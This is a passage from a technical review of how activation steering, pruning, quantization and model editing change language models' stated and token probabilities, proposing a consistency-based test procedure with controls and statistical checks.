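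At intermediate steering strengths, the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, sometimes interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and started again. This happened in 7.4% of steered replies. No model did this in 7,892 trials without steering. If a prompt asks for a probability, such a restart could leave two numbers in one reply.

Breakdown can also be harder to see. When Zhou steered strongly toward sadness in a test of emotion recognition, the model labeled 98.6% to 100% of the pictures "sadness". Every label was valid, but accuracy was at chance. The failure was easier to see in the building task, where strong steering under three settings made 75% to 89% of the descriptions run until they hit the length limit, compared with 1.5% without steering.

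To avoid such cases, Zhou chose the steering strength using the emotion task, before running the building test. Zhou accepted a setting only if the model kept at least 85% of its original accuracy on emotions and no more than 80% of its answers named the steered emotion. For each vector, Ong and colleagues instead found the widest range of strengths that did not damage the text. Both approaches keep broken text out of the results, but neither guarantees that probabilities remain meaningful at the chosen strength, because a model can write fluently and still state 90% for everything.

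### Removing attention layers

Pruning permanently removes parts of a model to make it smaller. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed attention layers from five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested the models on eight datasets. One at a time, they removed the layers that changed their input least, up to 16 of the 32 or 36 in each model. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the answer it chose, so these results concern token probabilities.

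Accuracy often changed little even after considerable pruning. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama 3 8B scored 81.5% before pruning and 80.6% with eight layers removed. But ECE increased in the Mistral and Llama models as pruning continued, and it sometimes varied widely while accuracy barely changed.

A small change in logits can worsen calibration without changing accuracy. If a model chooses between two options with log-odds of 2, its confidence is 88%. If pruning reduces the log-odds to 1, the model still chooses the same option, but with 73% confidence. If 88% of such answers are right, the model has gone from perfect calibration to an error of 15 points.

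The Qwen models were an exception because their ECE improved on the three datasets for classifying text as positive or negative. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that both confidence and accuracy fell, which brought them closer together. A lower ECE of this kind wouldn't necessarily help users. With 16 layers removed, the smaller Qwen model's accuracy on one set of movie reviews fell from 89.9% to 50.9%, about the same as guessing. If its confidence had also dropped to 50%, its ECE would have been close to zero.

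Testing only one level of pruning can make pruning look either helpful or harmful. On a set of tweets, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 62.4% with eight layers removed, then fell to 39.8% with twelve. Accuracy and ECE fluctuated more on datasets where the answer was just a token or two long. Tropeano and colleagues think this is because noise in a single token isn't averaged out over others. A stated percentage is also a few tokens long, so it could be similarly sensitive, though they did not test this.

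### Storing weights less precisely

Quantization keeps all of a model's parts but stores each weight with fewer bits, often 4 or 8 instead of 16. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) compared calibration at 4, 8 and 16 bits in five small models on five datasets. It measured calibration using bins with equal numbers of predictions, which avoids nearly empty bins. The effects were mostly small and had no consistent direction. At lower precision, calibration tended to improve in Mistral 7B but stayed the same or got worse in two Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, it improved at 8 bits, but the results at 4 bits were mixed.

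A few changes in confidence were larger. At 4 bits, Llama 2's average confidence fell by 13% on a test of toxic language, and Mistral's fell by 10% on a test of common sense. Lower confidence doesn't necessarily mean worse calibration. Llama's accuracy on the toxic-language test fell too, by 14%, so the gap between its confidence and accuracy may have stayed about the same.

An overall score can also hide differences between subjects. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, asked Llama 3 8B the same 3,000 trivia questions in a 16-bit and a 5-bit format. Confidence was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Cacioli measured discrimination by AUROC and by the M-ratio, which divides the sensitivity of the model's confidence (meta-d′) by the sensitivity of its answers (d′). An M-ratio of 1 means confidence is as informative as expected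 from how well the model answers.

| Subject | AUROC, 16-bit | AUROC, 5-bit | M-ratio, 16-bit | M-ratio, 5-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.680 | 0.710 | 1.54 | 0.61 |
| History | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Geography | 0.668 | 0.629 | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| Science | 0.643 | 0.619 | 1.44 | 1.35 |

Arts went from the best subject to the worst when ranked by M-ratio, but the order of all four subjects stayed the same when ranked by AUROC, with arts first in both formats. Cacioli concludes that quantization changed the M-ratio mainly through its denominator, and recommends AUROC for comparisons across formats.

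The evidence for a real reshuffling is weak. Dividing by d′ magnifies any error, because d′ was below 0.9 in every subject. Meta-d′ was also hard to measure. It differed by 0.32 between formats for arts, but elsewhere in the same study, differences of about 0.3 between two versions of the model were within the margin of error. The agreement on AUROC is also less striking than it looks. Four subjects would end up in the same order by chance one time in 24, and the gap between the best and worst subjects was 0.037 at 16 bits and 0.091 at 5 bits. Confidence may still have become more informative on arts questions and less informative on geography questions, a change that an average over all questions would mostly cancel out.

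Researchers often quantize models to fit them on their hardware. Martorell and Bianchi, for example, ran all their models at 4 bits. If someone compares an unsteered 16-bit model with a steered 4-bit one, the difference in their probabilities combines the effects of steering and quantization.

### Editing facts

Training on a narrow topic can have effects well outside it. Cacioli also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 651 geography examples meant to make the model more confident when it was right. The gap in average log-probability between right and wrong answers grew by only 0.009 in geography, but by 0.057 in science and 0.050 in arts.

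Model editing has the more precise aim of changing one fact in a model's weights. A successful edit should still affect other probabilities that depend on that fact. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance that a certain person studied law, and a 40% chance that the person became a politician if they did and 5% if they didn't. By the law of total probability, the chance that the person became a politician is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%. If an edit raises the probability that the person studied law to 95% and leaves the two conditional probabilities alone, the chance that they became a politician should rise to 0.95 × 40% + 0.05 × 5%, or about 38.3%. The probability that the person did not study law should fall from 90% to 5%. If the edited model still answers 8.5% and 90%, the edit has changed the probability that the person studied law without changing the two probabilities that depend on it.

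Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, tested whether editing one fact in a language model also correctly updates the probabilities of related statements. They generated training sentences from Wikidata, a public database of facts, with known statistical relations between the facts. This let them calculate the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would hold after seeing the same data, before and after an edit. They trained a small language model on the sentences, edited individual facts and compared its new probabilities with the calculated ones. The edits raised the probability of the new fact, but the probabilities of related statements mostly did not change as the calculations required. The result is evidence that success on the edited fact is a poor guide to success on related ones. It is less useful for estimating how today's models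 respond to editing, because the model was tiny by current standards.

The known statistics matter because, as with conflicting forecasts, the numbers alone don't show which one to change. In the law example, an edited model could also be consistent if it kept its 8.5% for a political career and lowered the 40%.

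## A test procedure for probabilities under intervention

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 70% before steering and 82% after. The model may now treat the event as more likely, or it may write higher numbers in answer to any question. A tester can tell which by also asking for the probability that the event won't happen, which should fall in the first case and rise in the second.

Several searches of the preprint server arXiv, up to early December 2026, found no study that ran a full set of consistency checks on a steered model. A tester therefore has to combine methods that researchers have used separately.

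### Belief and response bias

Let a be the log-odds the model gives to A, and n the log-odds it gives to not-A. Assume that each answer is the sum of a belief B, which changes sign when the question asks about the opposite event, and a response bias b, which stays the same:

a = B + b

n = −B + b

Subtracting the equations gives 2B and adding them gives 2b, so:

Belief: B = (a − n) / 2

Bias: b = (a + n) / 2

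"Belief" here is only a name for the part that changes sign. The formulas work for stated or token probabilities, as long as both answers use the same kind.

Answers of 70% and 30% have log-odds of 0.85 and −0.85. Adding 0.7 to the belief gives 1.55 and −1.55, or 82% and 18%. Adding 0.7 to the bias gives 1.55 and −0.15, or 82% and 46%.

| Change | A | Not-A | Total | Belief | Bias | Arbitrage score |
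|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | 100% | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Belief + 0.7 | 82% | 18% | 100% | 1.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias + 0.7 | 82% | 46% | 129% | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Both + 0.35 | 82% | 30% | 112% | 1.20 | 0.35 | 0.02 |

All three changes move the answer for A to 82%, so a tester who asks only about A can't tell them apart.

The arbitrage score depends on the belief as well as the bias. In terms of B and b, its formula for a negation pair becomes:

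Arbitrage = ln[1 + (cosh b − 1) / (cosh B + 1)], where cosh x = (e^x + e^−x) / 2

A bias of 0.7 gives an arbitrage score of 0.12 if the belief corresponds to 50%, but only 0.02 if it corresponds to 95%. A vector that strengthens a belief can therefore lower the arbitrage score without reducing the bias, so the results should report the bias separately.

### When the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that the bias is the same for both wordings. If it is b₁ for the question about A and b₂ for the opposite question, the estimated belief is wrong by (b₁ − b₂)/2. For example, a vector might add 0.7 to the log-odds for plain questions and nothing for questions that contain "not". Answers of 70% and 30% would become 82% and 30%, and the estimated belief would rise by 0.35 although the actual belief had not changed.

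Opposites that don't need the word "not" can solve this problem. If a bill must either pass or fail, a tester can ask four questions:

| Question | Log-odds | Answer if B = 0.85, b₁ = 0.7 and b₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Will it pass? | B + b₁ | 82% |
| Will it not pass? | −B + b₂ | 30% |
| Will it fail? | −B + b₁ | 46% |
| Will it not fail? | B + b₂ | 70% |

"Pass" and "fail" share the same bias, so half the difference between their log-odds gives the correct belief of 0.85.

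In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used reversed wordings in a similar way. They described a situation and a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and asked models whether using the tool is wise. In a reversed version, they asked whether using the tool is a mistake, so the answer in favor of acting is "No". Comparing the versions separates a reluctance to act from a preference for the word "No". Of 16 models, four had a strong preference for "No" and little or no reluctance to act. The other 12 remained reluctant after correction for this preference.

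That reluctance would count as belief in a test with negation pairs, because its effect reverses when the question is negated. Dong and colleagues could identify it as a bias only because a fixed rule determines the right answer to each of their questions. Similarly, a vector for optimism might raise the probability of an economic recovery and lower that of a continued recession, which would count as a change in belief under the formulas. A question set with both welcome and unwelcome events would reveal this pattern.

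The formulas also assume that a bias adds a constant to the log-odds. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that steering roughly fits this assumption over a limited range. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward personas such as narcissism and asked whether it would say various statements. The persona's answer was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a general preference for "Yes" could not explain the results. On average, the log-odds of the persona's answer changed roughly in proportion to steering strength, except at large strengths. The log-odds for individual questions can move in the opposite direction, as Braun and colleagues found.

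This assumption fails for a vector that moves every answer toward 50%. If the vector halves all log-odds, answers of 70% and 30% become about 60% and 40%. The formulas then give a weaker belief and no bias, though the vector may have changed only how the model uses the probability scale. This explanation is more likely if log-odds on unrelated questions shrink in the same proportion.

### Running the test

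1. Choose the questions before steering and keep them fixed. Include events that the vector should affect, unrelated events, and questions with known outcomes. For each event, write the exact opposite, a partition, a set for the and-or check and a series of thresholds, and put every question in at least three wordings. Don't reuse questions that helped to build the vector.
2. Fix the prompt, temperature, weight precision, layer and token position. Temperature matters because, as *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) finds, changing it alters both sensitivity and criterion. If the test covers confidence in the model's own answers, fix the answers too.
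3. Ask the unmodified model every question in a separate call, then repeat the whole run. The difference between the runs shows how much the answers vary without any intervention.
4. Ask the same questions at several strengths in both directions, and at zero. The results at zero should match the unmodified model, which checks the steering code.
5. At each strength, count the invalid answers and those at or near 0% and 100% before computing any scores.
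6. Compute the measures in the table from questions with valid answers at every strength, and give bounds for the missing ones.
7. Repeat the main comparisons with the controls.

| Measure | Questions |
|---|---|
| Belief and bias | Negation pairs |
| Arbitrage score | All sets of related questions |
| Rewording noise and persistent inconsistency | Sets in three wordings |
| Brier score, calibration and AUROC | Questions with known outcomes |
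| Order of the items | All events, ranked by probability |

To check whether steering changed the order of the items, a tester can compute the rank correlation between the steered and unmodified answers and compare it with the correlation between the two unmodified runs. If the unmodified runs correlate at 0.90, a correlation of 0.88 after steering does not indicate that steering damaged the order.

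The stated probabilities need room to rise or fall under the intervention. Potash used only items whose correct probabilities lay between 10% and 90%. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* took half its steering trials from the three highest confidence classes and half from the three lowest.

Steering in both directions helps to separate the intended effect from general damage. If a vector represents a trait, reversing it should reverse the effect, whereas damage may push answers the same way in both directions. For a measure f at strengths α and −α:

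Directional effect = [f(α) − f(−α)] / 2

Common effect = [f(α) + f(−α)] / 2 − f(0)

If the belief is 0.85 without steering, 1.45 at a strength of 1 and 0.05 at −1, the directional effect is 0.70 and the common effect is −0.10. The vector mostly moves the belief in the intended direction, but it also pulls it slightly toward 50% at both strengths.

The procedure deals with invalid answers first because steering can change whether a model answers at all. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) shows that a raw behavioral score can combine two separate effects of steering, and tests a method that explicitly controls for the unwanted one.

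The same sweep can include a test with new evidence. In the earlier example, a committee's approval raised a bill's chances from 30% to 56%, an increase of 1.10 in log-odds. If steering adds 0.7 to the log-odds of every answer, the approval should move the steered model from 46% to 72%, again an increase of 1.10. Bigelow and colleagues found that the effects of steering and of examples in the prompt add up in this way. If the steered model moves only from 46% to 60%, steering has halved its response to the evidence. This test can't show whether steering changed the model's belief or only biased its answers, because the update would be the same size in both cases.

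A full sweep with 100 events, eight questions per event, three wordings and nine strengths requires 21,600 answers per vector, or 432,000 for 20 random vectors. Testing the random vectors on only the negation pairs, with one wording and the two most informative strengths, reduces their total to 8,000.

### Controls

Random vectors of the same size show how much any disturbance of that size changes the answers. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) is a good example of this control. It built a direction for correctness from 200 questions and tested it on 617 others at 20 strengths, alongside random vectors and vectors at right angles to the learned one. Moving along the learned direction from the strongest negative setting to the strongest positive changed the result by 9.1 percentage points. The other vectors had no significant effect.

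A stricter control than a random vector uses the same examples as the real vector but shuffles their labels before averaging. The resulting vector points in a direction along which the model's activations normally vary, whereas a random vector may point in a direction that has little effect on later layers.

Steering at an unrelated token tests whether the position matters. In the Gemma experiments, steering at the control token had no effect even though probes could decode confidence there, so a tester should choose the control token by its role in the prompt rather than by probe results. This control isn't available if the tester adds the vector at every token.

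Comparing steering with a prompt that asks for the same change, such as an instruction to be more cautious, shows whether steering does anything the prompt doesn't. The comparison is fair only if the text stays coherent under both. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports text coherence scores of 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting.

A prompt can also shift the correct probability by a known amount. Telling a model that 70% of similar cases are positive, instead of 50%, should raise its log-odds of a positive case by 0.85. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave models base rates when they judged whether a human or an AI had written a text. Base models shifted by less than the base rates implied, and most models with further training shifted by more. A tester who knows how a model responds to a stated base rate can better judge whether a shift under steering is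 large.

Asking unrelated questions can show whether an intervention affects more than its target. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering a model toward sadness also changed its readings for anger. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) checked for a general "Yes" bias with 20 questions whose correct answer is "No". It ran 750 steered trials per question in each of two models and found little bias. In Llama, the exception was a question about whether snakes have eyelids, which the model answered "Yes" in 11.2% of trials.

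However, questions with obvious answers are a weak test for bias. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 1%, a bias of 0.7 raises it only to 2%. The unrelated set therefore also needs questions that the unmodified model answers with probabilities near 50%.

The cosine-similarity check from the Gemma experiments shows whether activations stay in their natural range. At the line break, the lower limit of that range was 0.998. Adding a vector at right angles to the activation keeps the similarity above that limit only if the vector's length is below about 6% of the activation's. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* used settings of 6% and 15%. An activation can pass this check and still lie unusually far along the steering direction, so its position along that direction needs a separate comparison.

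### Reading the results

| Pattern | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The belief shifts on target events, related answers shift to match, and bias and unrelated answers stay the same | A change specific to those events |
| The bias shifts by a similar amount on target and unrelated questions | A general response bias |
| Log-odds shrink toward 0 on all questions, but their order stays the same | A change in how the model uses the scale |
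| One question shifts, but its opposite and related questions don't | A change tied to that question or wording |
| Averages stay the same, but rewording noise rises | Less stable answers |
| Random vectors, or both steering directions, have the same effect | General disturbance |
| ECE and the Brier score improve, but AUROC doesn't | Better scaling, with no clear gain in information |
| The Brier score and AUROC both improve on new questions | Probabilities that carry more information about outcomes |
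| AUROC falls to 0.5 | Loss of information about outcomes |
| AUROC falls clearly below 0.5 | A reversed order, which a uniform bias can't produce |

Real results will often combine several patterns. In a test of when to call a software tool, Dong and colleagues steered five models toward acting. Mistral-24B's share of calls rose from 37% to 55% and its criterion fell from 0.39 to −0.13, while its accuracy fell by 3.2 points. The criterion also fell in the other four models, and accuracy changes across all five ranged from −3.8 to +0.5 points. Steering made the models readier to act without making them much better at judging when they should.

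A reversed order is uncommon, but it can rule out a preference for one answer as the explanation. Laubrock found that models often rated human texts as more likely to be AI-written than AI texts were, although probes on the models' activations separated the two well. A preference for the answer "human" would have lowered the ratings of both kinds of text without reversing their order.

Rounding limits how small an inconsistency a tester can interpret. It changes each answer by at most half a step, so it can add at most half a step to the Dutch-book profit with a capped stake. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, which makes the limit 0.00005. With whole percentages the limit is 0.005, and with multiples of five it is 0.025. GPT-OSS-120B's average profit of 0.002 is far above the four-decimal limit, but a tester who collected whole percentages could not rule out rounding as the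 cause of a profit that size.

### Uncertainty

Asking the same questions with and without steering makes the estimate of the average shift much more precise. Suppose log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5 across questions, and the shifts from steering have a standard deviation of 0.3. With the same 100 questions in both conditions, the average shift has a standard error of 0.03, compared with 0.21 if each condition uses a different set of 100 questions.

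To compute confidence intervals, the tester should resample whole events, keeping all of each event's related questions, wordings and strengths together. An event with eight questions in three wordings produces 24 answers that are not independent, and treating them as if they were could make the intervals almost five times too narrow (√24 ≈ 4.9). Laubrock grouped 300 chat messages in a similar way, keeping each human message with the AI versions based on it, which left 61 groups to resample.

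The choice of examples used to build the vector adds uncertainty to the test. Braun and colleagues found that vectors built from 5 to 30 examples varied widely from sample to sample, while vectors built from 200 to 500 were almost identical. If only a few examples are available, the tester can rebuild the vector from different samples and repeat the test with each version.

Testing many steering strengths makes false positives likely. Eight strengths and six measures give 48 comparisons, and with the usual 5% threshold, an average of 2.4 would appear significant even if steering did nothing. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it here to about 0.1%.

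The sign-flip test that Potash used to compare models also works for comparing steering strengths. If steering has no effect, each event's shift is as likely to be positive as negative. The test flips the signs of the shifts at random 20,000 times and counts how often the resulting average is at least as large as the observed average. One could instead fit one slope per measure over the range where the response is roughly linear, which reduces the 48 comparisons to six.

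### The closest existing studies

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* ran all ten of Paleka and colleagues' checks before and after training a model, but not under steering. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* tested several logical rules before and after editing facts. The average negation error rose only from 0.22 to 0.23, and the errors for "and" and "or" stayed the same. But when an edit should have changed a related fact, the edited model got that fact right only 1% of the time. An average violation score can therefore stay almost the same even when an intervention fails to change related answers that it should have changed.

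Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) ran the closest steering experiment, in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They moved Llama 2 13B's representation of a premise along a direction associated with truth, then used a probe to read the probability of a related statement. Moving the premise toward "false" lowered the probability of statements it implied, by up to about 10 percentage points, and raised the probability of statements it contradicted. Both changes are in the right direction, but the probabilities came from the model's activations, not its answers. The study also scored the probes for consistency, but on the unsteered model.

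### Questions the procedure leaves open

The consistency checks can't show that a steered belief is correct, since consistent forecasts can be inaccurate. Answers of 70% and 30% to a statement and its negation pass the negation check, and so do 82% and 18%. Finding out which are better requires comparing groups of forecasts with outcomes, because a single event is compatible with either number.

The tests also can't distinguish a changed belief from a consistent imitation of someone who holds it. A vector might make the model write as an optimistic forecaster would and adjust every related answer to fit. The difference may not matter to someone using the forecasts until a new prompt gives the model another role. Repeating the test with several roles would at least show how consistently the change persists across them.

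An intervention that changes a model's stated probabilities may not change its token probabilities. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* gives the example of a model that is 80% confident about the title of Beyoncé's latest album. The model could give the title a token probability of 80%, or it could be certain to write the title followed by "I am 80% sure of it". An intervention that raises the token probability to 95% might leave the written 80% unchanged. The tester therefore has to run the procedure separately for each kind of probability. If only one changes, the tests don't show which better represents what the model has learned about the event.
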